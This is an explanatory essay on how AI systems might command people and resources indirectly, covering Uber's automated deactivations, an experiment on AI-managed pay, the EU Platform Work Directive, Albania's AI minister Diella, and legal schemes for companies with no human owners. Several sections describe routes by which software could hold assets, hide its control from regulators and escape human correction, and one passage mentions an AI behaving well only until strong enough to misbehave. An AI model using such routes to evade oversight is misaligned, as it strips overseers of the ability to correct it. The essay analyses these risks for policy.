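In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros over how it deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022, saying the company had failed to inform them properly or to provide adequate human review. The case grew out of a collective complaint that a French human rights league filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that Uber's software could automatically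 suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. Uber told the Associated Press that it had ended these policies years ago and would appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

Platforms can control workers more finely by adjusting their pay than by deactivating their accounts. Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible* cites Oxford research finding that 82 per cent of longer-serving Uber drivers earned less per hour after the company introduced dynamic pay. One driver suspected that the app had held back rides when he was one trip short of a $100 bonus, though Uber disputed the research that included his account. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*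 reports that workers under such systems can't predict their income and may earn different amounts from one another for much the same work.

These platforms are good evidence that large numbers of people will take directions from software day after day. They are weaker evidence about AI-run institutions, because human managers chose the goals and could change the rules. The drivers were also dealing with a company that had a bank account, lawyers and a recognised name.

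### When the threat of dismissal works

A driver fears deactivation only if the account is worth keeping. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz model this reasoning in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). An employer in their model can't watch everyone all the time, so a worker may slack unnoticed. The worker weighs the effort saved now against the chance of dismissal multiplied by what they would lose if dismissed.

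Suppose a driver could earn 500 euros a week elsewhere and would give up 40 euros a week to avoid the effort of driving well. A week of careless driving carries a 20 per cent risk of deactivation, and a deactivated driver needs ten weeks to find another job as good as this one. If the app pays 550 euros a week, a driver who drives well is 10 euros a week better off than elsewhere, after subtracting 40 for effort. Deactivation would therefore cost the driver 100 euros over the ten weeks, and a 20 per cent risk of it is an expected loss of 20 euros. This is less than the 40 euros the driver gains by being careless, so the threat of deactivation does not deter careless driving.

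At 560 euros the two sides are equal, and any higher wage gives the driver a reason to take care. If the platform catches carelessness only 5 per cent of the time, the balancing wage rises to 620 euros. With the original risk of getting caught, it falls to 360 euros if the driver could earn only 300 elsewhere. The paper's title refers to the role of unemployment in the model. If every fired worker could immediately get an equally good job, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, so the threat of dismissal depends on unemployment.

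Wrongful deactivations weaken the incentive too. If careful drivers in the example also faced a 10 per cent risk of deactivation each week, carelessness would add only 10 percentage points to that risk, and the platform would have to pay at least 580. By this reasoning, the mistakes that Texan workers reported are costly to the platform as well as unfair. Deactivation is also less of a deterrent to workers with a second app, because they can switch to it the same evening.

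An employer has to pay workers more than their alternatives do and detect bad work often enough, and an AI system with money can do both as well as a human can. However, the model leaves out loyalty, habit and hope, and people have sometimes kept working for months without pay.

### An experiment on pay under AI managers

An AI system could direct workers more cheaply if they minded a pay cut less when it came from a machine. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested this in a workplace they built inside the video game Minecraft. Each of 382 workers had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. A manager watched and then rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, with a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents to match. The workers also reported their motivation and how fair they found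 the ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to four kinds of manager. The first two were human participants who had done well in training, and the second kind also received advice from a rule-based AI, which judged how quickly a worker advanced through the steps towards a pickaxe. The third was this AI deciding alone, and the fourth was a decision-tree model trained on people's assessments of recorded games. The last two columns give the estimated change in fairness and motivation compared with a human manager.

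| Manager | Workers | Rated advanced | Average bonus per round | Fairness | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94 | 46% | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human with AI advice | 95 | 31% | 26 cents | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| Rule-based AI | 98 | 1% | 18 cents | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Decision-tree AI | 95 | 1% | 11 cents | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The rule-based AI cut bonuses by about 40 per cent, and the decision-tree AI by about 60 per cent. Only the decision-tree AI produced statistically significant falls in fairness and motivation. Under human managers, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own opinion of their skill, but this link was roughly half as strong under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think that people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine, and warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

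The result is weaker than the 40 per cent suggests. Every participant also received a fixed fee of $7.80, so three rounds under the rule-based AI cost a worker about 33 cents, or 4 per cent, of a total of roughly $8.67. People may well ignore so small a loss, whoever is responsible. The motivation estimate for the rule-based AI is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.20 to 0.05, includes a larger fall than the one measured under the decision-tree AI.

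Part of the pay gap came from generous human managers, who rated 46 per cent of performances as advanced although only 31 per cent of workers had described themselves that way. Dong and colleagues list further limits: their participants were mostly young men who played Minecraft, the session lasted about 40 minutes, and nobody could talk to the manager or to other workers.

By contrast, Human Resources Online's *Employees more likely to quit when AI makes promotion and pay decisions* reports research from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in which staff felt less committed to their employer, and more inclined to quit or retaliate, when AI handled promotions, pay rises and performance reviews. Saying that one intends to quit is much easier than quitting, but some of the difference may also be because a promotion matters more to most people than a few cents in a game.

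### Drivers who act together

Workers who can talk to each other have more options than the Minecraft players had. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were simultaneously switching off their apps. The pricing software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back on to collect the higher fares. They could do this without negotiating with a manager because they understood how the software responded.

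The tactic is weak because a driver who stays online while the others log off gets the higher fare without waiting, and because the company can rewrite the pricing rule once it notices. Software can also penalise collective action without anyone ordering it to. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system for allocating shifts, which reduced riders' access to work if they had missed a shift, even when they had been ill or on strike.

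### What EU law requires before a worker loses an account

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, pay compensation.

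Software may still offer the jobs, set the prices and monitor the work, but platforms must explain how it operates. The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact each other and must not monitor what they write there.

Requiring a person to sign off on the software's decisions may change little. Someone who had to decide 400 proposed suspensions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and would probably approve most of them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that person would have formal authority while the software kept real authority. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, rather than a procedural formality. The directive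 addresses this by requiring enough reviewers, who must have the power to override the software and be protected from dismissal for doing so.

Most of this is not yet national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and Haász (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, adds Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Germany's upper house had recently asked the government for one and suggested making food delivery platforms employ their riders directly instead of through subcontractors, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*. On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly,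 fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Platforms can face penalties even where the directive is not in force, as Uber did, because the EU's general data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. But the violations ended in 2022 and the fine came in 2026, long after a driver who lost an account in 2018 had to find other work.

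### Checking, insuring and repeating skilled work

An agent can pay a stranger in a few seconds, but checking what the stranger did is harder. Requesters on RentAHuman mostly rely on what the worker sends them. By YeckehZaare's count, they asked for written confirmation in 58 per cent of tasks, a photo in 37 per cent and a video in 27 per cent. They asked for proof of the worker's identity in nearly a third.

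Such evidence works best when it is what the requester wanted to buy. If the task is to photograph a glacier, the geotagged photograph also proves that the work was done. A photograph of a repaired pump can show that the cover is back on, but not whether the seal will last the winter. This may be why research fieldwork made up 30 of the 72 tasks from accounts labelled as agents or bots, though those tasks were posted under only 20 names, so the pattern could be accidental.

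Ride-hailing passengers check almost every job at no cost to the company. They notice wrong turns and rate the driver, while the phone records the route. The port's AI administrator, by contrast, would have to pay a surveyor to check the work. Escrow doesn't solve this problem, because holding back money until proof arrives protects the buyer only to the extent that the proof is reliable. A stranger hired once also has no future wages to lose, so the threat of dismissal that Shapiro and Stiglitz described is absent.

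Accidents are a further difficulty because, as Simet and Bacciarelli point out, many platform workers have no sick pay or injury insurance. Someone who accepts $25 to inspect a roof could fall through it and face costs thousands of times larger than the fee. Experienced contractors will want to know who is liable before they start, and an anonymous client may not satisfy them, however much money it has. The people most willing to work without an answer may be those with the fewest alternatives, and they may not have the right skills.

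Skilled work also has to go right repeatedly. If a stranger gets each step of a ten-step job right 95 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. Employers usually deal with this by keeping people long enough to learn the work, as Andon Labs did at its shop. But experience makes workers harder to replace. A delivery platform can find another courier within minutes, but a port that dismisses the only mechanic who understands its dredger may miss the dredging season.

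## Albania's AI minister and the award of public contracts

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised to put an AI system called Diella in charge of public procurement, the purchase of works, goods and services by public bodies. Procurement is a strong form of indirect command because it combines money with legal authority. The treasury pays the winning firm under a contract that courts will enforce. A ministry can buy a road tunnel this way, and hundreds of people who have never dealt with the ministry will dig it.

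### How the rules of a tender choose the winner

A public body usually invites firms to bid in a tender. Before bids arrive, someone writes the specification, sets the highest acceptable price and decides how to score the offers.

Suppose a public port puts a dredging job out to tender. Firm A bids 3.6 million euros and gets 60 points out of 100 for technical quality, while firm B bids 4 million and gets 90. A common formula gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionally fewer, so B gets 90. A wins by 92 points to 90 if price counts for 80 per cent of the total, but B wins by 90 to 80 if price and quality count equally. A price ceiling of 3.9 million euros would exclude B before scoring, and a requirement for a type of ship that only B owns would exclude A. Each of these choices could look proper to someone reading the tender documents.

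Albania's Public Procurement Agency often finds that authorities have set needless or disproportionate criteria, according to Scan TV. The agency told them to base demands for staff, equipment and licences on what the contract requires, and not to shorten the time allowed for bids without good reason. Rama told officials that 70 per cent of one set of reviewed procedures had poorly drafted criteria, according to Albanian Daily News' *PM Reveals Report on Public Procurement*. At 21 of 25 institutions, 30 to 40 per cent of tenders involved only one firm. When only one firm bids, the scoring hardly matters, and whoever wrote the criteria may already have chosen the winner, though a lone bid may also just reflect a small market.

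The power to award public contracts is valuable, and its alleged abuse has led to criminal charges in Albania. International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025) reports that prosecutors announced an indictment of Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku in October 2025, alleging that she had manipulated the procurement of the 190-million-euro Llogara Tunnel.

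### What the decree gave Diella

Diella started work on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The government created Diella in cooperation with Microsoft, the Associated Press reported (Semini, 2025). According to the Albanian government, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

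On 11 September Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Diella would oversee all public procurement contracts, be immune to bribes and intimidation, and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award every public tender.

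The presidential decree was much more modest, making Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, according to a translation by AI World. News reports disagree about the decree's date and article number but agree that it makes Rama responsible. Diella was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet on 15 September, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

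DW also reported the main constitutional objection, that Article 100 requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj argued that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way no algorithm can be. A philosopher in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* worried that people would treat the machine as perfect and feel unable to go against its decisions.

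Under the decree, the government can argue that Diella is software and that Rama answers for it as he would for any other tool. This defence works only if Diella is not really a minister. Rama used it on 18 September, when he played a video of Diella to parliament. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he explained that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, so it was using his speaking time. In the video, Diella told the deputies that it was constitutional even if it was not human. Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out.

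Diella therefore lacked the first of the five conditions for indirect command, recognition in its own right. If it had written to a building firm the next morning to award a motorway contract, the firm would have had to ask whether Rama or some authorised official had approved the award.

### From a chatbot to a plan for procurement

In the following months, nobody outside the government could find evidence that Diella had decided anything. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) described Diella as still a chatbot, though it had just won an innovation award in Dubai. The actor Anila Bisha was suing the government, saying her contract allowed it to use her face and voice only for the e-Albania assistant and only for a year.

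*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) reports that legal amendments passed in 2024, before Albania had an AI minister, allow AI systems to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, freeze and unfreeze tenders during complaints, and monitor how contracts are carried out. Brojka found that the amendments did not settle who would be liable when a system went wrong, or how it would be monitored. She understood that AKSHI, the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, would buy a different AI system for procurement. In her view, the talk of an AI minister overseeing tenders was mostly political communication.

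The timetable also slipped. At a Franco-Albanian event in 2025, Rama said he expected an AI system covering 95 per cent of the procurement process to be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Tirfax News. Periskopi's *Rama* (2025) reports that he also gave 2026 as the target in Berlin in October 2025, a month after the new cabinet took office. In September 2026 Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister for the economy and innovation, gave a target of autumn 2027. She announced it as the state's Centralised Purchasing Operator signed an agreement for six months of technical help from UNOPS, a United Nations agency with expertise in procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

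The government presented its new procurement model on 17 November 2026. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster, named "Minister Diella" as the presenter in its headline. The broadcaster also announced a second virtual assistant, called Gjoni (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

Rama's speech that day, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, is the most detailed account so far of what Diella is supposed to do. He wanted AI to analyse risks, draft the tender documents and help carry out the procedure. Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the examination and scoring of bids. These choices decided between firms A and B at the port.

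Diella would apparently propose specifications and scores, because Rama added that it was preparing to offer algorithmic solutions at every stage. "Supervision" alone could mean that officials write a specification and Diella checks it for needless demands. According to the agency's introduction to the speech, technology will support each step while humans continue to make the decisions. Neither passage explains what an official would have to do before accepting a proposal. Rama described the government as ready to start building the system, so it did not exist yet.

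The plan is more definite about bidders' documents. Bidders now collect certificates from various offices, and officials can lose or tamper with them. Diella would instead assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registries, and the business could open it with one click. A separate English-language text from the Albanian Government describes a process from market research through bidding to contract monitoring, with every interaction on screen and traceable.

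Rama also defended the existing, human-run system. He said that contracts negotiated directly without a published notice fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, and that only 23 per cent of Albanian contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If the figures are right, Albania improved its procurement considerably without an AI minister. However, they do not show how many of the competitions were genuine, and prosecutors suspect that some at AKSHI were not.

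### The investigation of AKSHI

AKSHI runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure, including Diella. In December 2025 Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. The Special Anti-Corruption Prosecution, SPAK, alleges that a criminal group rigged AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that tender criteria favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

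The allegations also include violence. Tirana Times reported that, according to SPAK, suspects had threatened and coerced rival companies into withdrawing appeals, so that preselected firms won even when an appeal might have changed the ranking. The investigation also implicated a senior Tirana police officer, who was suspended. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, described kickbacks that allegedly included cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

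In August 2026 the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies faced charges, but prosecutors had not yet indicted any of them, according to IntelliNews. At the end of that month the authorities arrested the businessman Ergys Agasi. Prosecutors accuse him and another man of creating the group, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, published after the first arrests. The High Court later replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*. She was still under investigation on 12 October.

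If the allegations are true, the new system would have blocked only some of the methods used. Officials would find it harder to tamper with a bidder's certificates if the data came straight from the registries. They might also find it harder to slip in a requirement that only one firm could meet, if Diella were good at spotting these and officials could not overrule it quietly. But the software could not protect an entrepreneur from kidnappers. If he withdrew his appeal under threat, the system would record a valid withdrawal, and an automated complaints procedure might unfreeze the tender within seconds.

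Someone could still corrupt Diella's decisions by changing its settings, even though Diella itself cannot be bribed. In the port example, raising the weight of price from 50 to 80 per cent moves the contract from B to A. A corrupt administrator with access to that setting could affect hundreds of tenders with one change, without approaching each evaluation committee. Bias could also be less deliberate. Brojka warns that a system trained on past awards may learn to prefer firms that won through hidden corruption, and may make their next win look objective.

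### What an official's signature decides

The government's assurance that humans will still make the decisions rests on the idea that authority belongs to whoever signs. This is partly right, because an official can refuse to sign and a court can hold that official to account, as the case against the AKSHI suspects shows. The contract binds the state because an authorised person approved it, and a supplier who doubts Diella's legal standing can rely on that approval.

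Albania has promised to align its laws with those of the EU before it joins. DW reported that the EU's AI Act treats systems like Diella as high-risk, but Brojka points to exemptions for AI that performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work that a human later reviews. A government could therefore face lighter legal duties because an official reviews the result, so it matters whether the official actually checks it.

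As with the suspension of platform workers, though, officials might keep formal authority while the software that prepared the file in effect made the decision. A procurement expert told Brojka that staff needed training so that they would not rely on AI unquestioningly in place of their own knowledge.

The order of events in a tender favours this second possibility, because the signature comes last. An official who recalculates a ranked list of bids using the same criteria will get the same ranking. To discover that the criteria were biased, the official would have to know which firms didn't bid and why. People who do market research learn this by talking to suppliers. Under the government's plan, that research would also take place on screen, so officials might gradually lose the knowledge they need to disagree.

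Spot checks would help only if they were frequent. Suppose a system prepares 100 tenders and four of them have skewed criteria. An official who re-examines five tenders chosen at random has only a 19 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four.

Officials also have a personal incentive to accept the system's proposals. If they choose another firm, they may have to explain that choice to prosecutors, but if they accept the proposal, they can cite the software's recommendation. A Facebook user quoted by Tirana Times predicted, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

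The government could test whether officials check the system's proposals by planting files with known faults, such as a licence requirement that has nothing to do with the contract, and counting how many the officials catch. It has not announced such a test. The number of proposals that officials reject would be a weaker test, because if they accept 99 in 100, the system may be very good or the officials may not be reading the files.

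For now, requiring an official's signature is enough to keep authority in human hands, since there is no public evidence that Diella has prepared a tender for anyone to sign. If the government builds the system Rama described, authority over routine purchases could easily pass to Diella in practice, even if officials still sign. The Centralised Purchasing Operator has already run more than 1,000 procedures for dozens of institutions, and few officials will want to review the specification for every order of printer paper. For a large contract such as a 190-million-euro tunnel, rival bidders and their lawyers will give officials plenty of reasons to review the tender.

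That would support the weak claim, that indirect command is enough while human institutions work normally. An AI system could influence which firms win many public contracts without owning anything or holding a valid office. It would not support the strong claim, because Rama could order officials to ignore Diella's proposals, and they would have good reason to obey him. Some of the influence might also belong to whoever sets the system's weights and chooses its training data. They could steer contracts without signing any, and Albania has not yet decided who would be liable for the result.

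## Companies without human owners and what the law lets them do

Diella depends on officials' signatures because Albanian law does not recognise it as a minister. An AI system in private business could get recognition by running a company instead. A company already has legal personhood and acts only through whoever controls it, so software that controlled a company with no human owners could use the company's legal standing as if it were its own.

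Legal standing matters most when one side of a bargain has to perform before the other. Suppose software with no port authority behind it placed the 4-million-euro order to dredge the port's channel. If the dredging company cleared the channel and no money arrived, it would have nobody to sue. If the software paid 1 million euros in advance and the dredging ship never came, no court would hear its claim, because courts enforce contracts only between parties they recognise. The two could still split the job into 40 instalments of 100,000 euros, each payable after a few days' work, so neither could lose more than one instalment. A loan cannot work this way, because the lender has to hand over the money first.

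### Four steps to a company without members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed the limited liability company (LLC) as a legal form for software that does business on its own account. An LLC's owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts and can set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement.

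Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, divided the procedure for creating a company without human owners into four steps. First, a founder who owns, for example, vending machines and the software that manages them files the usual papers with a state to form a company and becomes its only member. She then has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever the software determines. Next, she transfers the machines, the computers and any rights in the code to the company. Finally, she withdraws, leaving a company that owns property and can make contracts but has no members to overrule the software.

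The company is the party to every contract, and the software never becomes a legal person. The operating agreement makes the company's decisions depend on the software's output, much as a lease can tie the rent to a published price index without making the index a tenant. Bayern therefore thinks that even a simple program would be enough, such as one that brokers cloud storage. The program would need a way to get a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default, but the founder could put one on retainer before she left.

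### The 90-day rule

The first step, forming a company with a single member, is uncontroversial because such companies are common. Another scholar's work suggests that the second step may fail because an agreement to follow whatever software outputs may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts. Most of the dispute is about the founder's withdrawal.

The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that states can adopt, requires a company to dissolve after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern argues that this is only a default, which the company's operating agreement can change. The act lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. On this reading, a founder could write an agreement that allows 90 years instead.

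Some states' statutes are more permissive as written. Nevada allows 180 days to replace a company's last member, or any other period set in the company's articles or operating agreement, according to the text published by FindLaw. Virginia allows a company to start without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member. A founder needs only one such state, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, wherever it does business.

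The company would also continue to exist for a time after missing the deadline, because dissolution begins a period of winding up, sometimes lasting years, in which it can still sell property, pay debts and go to court. Someone who was never a member may be in charge by then, and Bayern suggests that a contract could bind that person too. Even a strict 90-day limit would leave the company time to get a good deal done through others. If it had money in the bank, it could order and pay for a dredging job before it dissolved.

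### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer rejected this reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). By Bayern's account, Scherer relied partly on New York's definition of an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and concluded that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute allows a company to survive without members for a time in some circumstances.

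Scherer also thought the result so absurd that judges would find a way to prevent it. Bayern replies with an example in which a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that a robot controls the company and go to court. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered, or what a judge should do with the house. Returning it to the seller would be unfair unless the seller gave back the money.

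Bayern's argument about the text is the stronger one. The example of the house is less persuasive, because the robot's company paid in full and nobody lost anything. A seller who was still owed $300,000 would have a strong reason to attack the company's standing, or to defend it, depending on who else could be made to pay. People can also refuse to deal with the company long before a dispute reaches a judge. If it had needed a mortgage, a loan officer could have turned it down for having no human to answer questions.

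Bayern offers two other structures in case a court requires an LLC to have members. In the first, the founder creates two companies, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company then has a member, so the 90-day period never starts. Corporate law has long denied votes to shares held in a circle like this, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule.

The second structure keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 to vote against everything, although 11 would be enough to block a change. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blogs, Bayern (2019) asked whether a company whose thousands of members can act only unanimously really differs from one with no members. A judge can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member sues, but American judges rarely do.

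The software would have much less security if the founder stayed on as the sole member, because she could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and keep the profits. In terms of the five conditions, she would be a rival claimant with a better legal title than the software's.

### The company as a disguise

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it dangerous. LoPucki argues that software can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, and can use a company's identity to trade without revealing that it is software. Most American states let companies register without naming their owners, so officials cannot tell which ones have no human controller. If one government started looking for such a company, it could move its registration elsewhere.

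*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that many states still do not require an LLC to disclose its owners, and that companies formed in the United States are exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government.

LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program. The prediction is plausible for fraud and money laundering, where a respectable company name is useful. It is less plausible for crimes that require hired help. A criminal cannot sue a smuggler who keeps the goods, so criminals rely on reputation and violence to enforce their bargains, and registering a company does not provide either.

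An AI would find it harder to hide behind an ordinary corporation than behind an LLC. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that American law requires the managers of corporations to be natural persons but allows legal persons, such as other companies, to manage other kinds of firm. The article recommends keeping this division and allowing AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms, because failures in corporations could do more damage to outsiders.

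### Looking for a real case

The companies in Bayern's essays are invented, and in 2019 he expected some of the legal questions to remain unanswered until people saw such structures in practice. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a more practical study, in which the clinic examined Wyoming's rules for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose participants make decisions through software and digital tokens instead of a board. Wyoming lets a DAO register as an LLC, and the clinic explored whether an AI could be the managing member of such an LLC or hold a membership interest of its own.

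Token voting might give an AI system a say in a company's decisions without anyone appointing it. A forum post, *legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, points out that AI systems able to hold tokens could vote on what a token-governed company does, and asks what would happen if they became the majority. The company would still have its human founders on file, and its bank might never learn how the votes were divided.

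Andon Market is a different case, since Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff. A company with no human controller might be hard to recognise from outside. Operating agreements are private, and Bayern observes that a founder could also give the state a false member's name. A bank's compliance staff or the other side in a lawsuit would be most likely to discover the truth.

### Companies owned by humans and run by AIs

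Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to make AI-run businesses official and visible. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do now, but courts could make them pay more if they had left the company without enough money to cover foreseeable harm or had used it to hide a fraud.

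An A-corp would act through cryptographic keys. Its owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AIs. One might be allowed to read the company's email and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each digital signature against a public registry, which would also show how much that AI was allowed to commit. The dredging company at the port had to work out whether the board had authorised the system's order, which a registry would have let it check in less than a second.

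The keys would also determine who bears the loss from a mistake. An act would count as the company's own if and only if it was done with a valid key, even if a subordinate AI had misused its permission. A manager that gave the master key to a dishonest AI would have no legal remedy.

The proposal aims to connect every action by an AI to a human whom a court can find, and to give courts something to punish when that human could not have prevented the harm. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so it is hard to say which one committed a fraud. Arbel and colleagues argue that this matters less if all of them depend on one company's assets. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so a court can hinder it by taking these away. Managers would therefore share control only with AIs whose goals they trusted, and companies that chose badly would run out of money.

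This deterrent works like the threat of dismissal in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model and has the same weakness. A company with $50,000 in assets has little to lose from a $5 million fraud, particularly if the AI can move the proceeds out of the court's reach. Arbel and colleagues accept that their scheme would not by itself stop an AI that behaved well only until it was strong enough to misbehave. But they think it would make lawful business relatively more attractive, and that other A-corps would have reasons to resist an AI that broke the rules, because they also profit from an orderly market.

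An A-corp could meet all five conditions for indirect command in normal times, since banks and courts would recognise it and its human owner would have no reason to interfere. The owner could still take all the assets as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that owners of successful companies might instead let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would be doing so for commercial reasons and could stop after a bad year.

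They also respond to the worry that AIs would gradually accumulate most of the economy's wealth. They argue that the gains from automation will go to someone in any case, that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors. This assumes that governments that depended less on human workers would still act for their voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

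### Who may take software that nobody owns

A-corps would always have an owner on record. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers what should happen when an AI has no such owner. A program might automatically collect articles from the web, email them to subscribers and receive their payments. It would keep doing this even if the record of its ownership were lost. Some owners might lose the record deliberately. A tax-filing program with no traceable owner could avoid tax on its income, undercut its competitors and eventually drive them out of business.

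Fagan would use old property rules to decide who owns an AI. An AI that can be traced to its creator would belong to that person, and software on a private server would belong to the server's owner. If nobody can trace the owner and the code runs on a large cloud provider's machines, it would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. If capturing the software costs more than it is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

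Under such a rule, anyone who broke into the accounts of an AI system with no owner could keep the money and have a court confirm their title to it. A larger fortune would attract more skilled attackers, and the AI could not call the police. Today a thief who empties a company's account has to hide from the company's owners, so even an owner who never looks at the accounts provides some protection.

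### State laws against AI personhood

While scholars design companies for AIs, American legislators have been trying to deny AIs legal personhood. At least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed such laws, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. In June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and the Nonhuman Rights Project was challenging Utah's law in court.

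Few of these measures began as attempts to stop AIs from doing business. Washington's measure came after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river, and its list of things that cannot be persons includes weather and astronomical objects. The sponsor of Oklahoma's measure wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software.

A law that only denies personhood to AI systems would probably not block Bayern's method. The Utah measure bars state officials from granting an AI any form of legal personhood, according to *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*. But an official who registers an LLC grants personhood to the LLC, not to the software.

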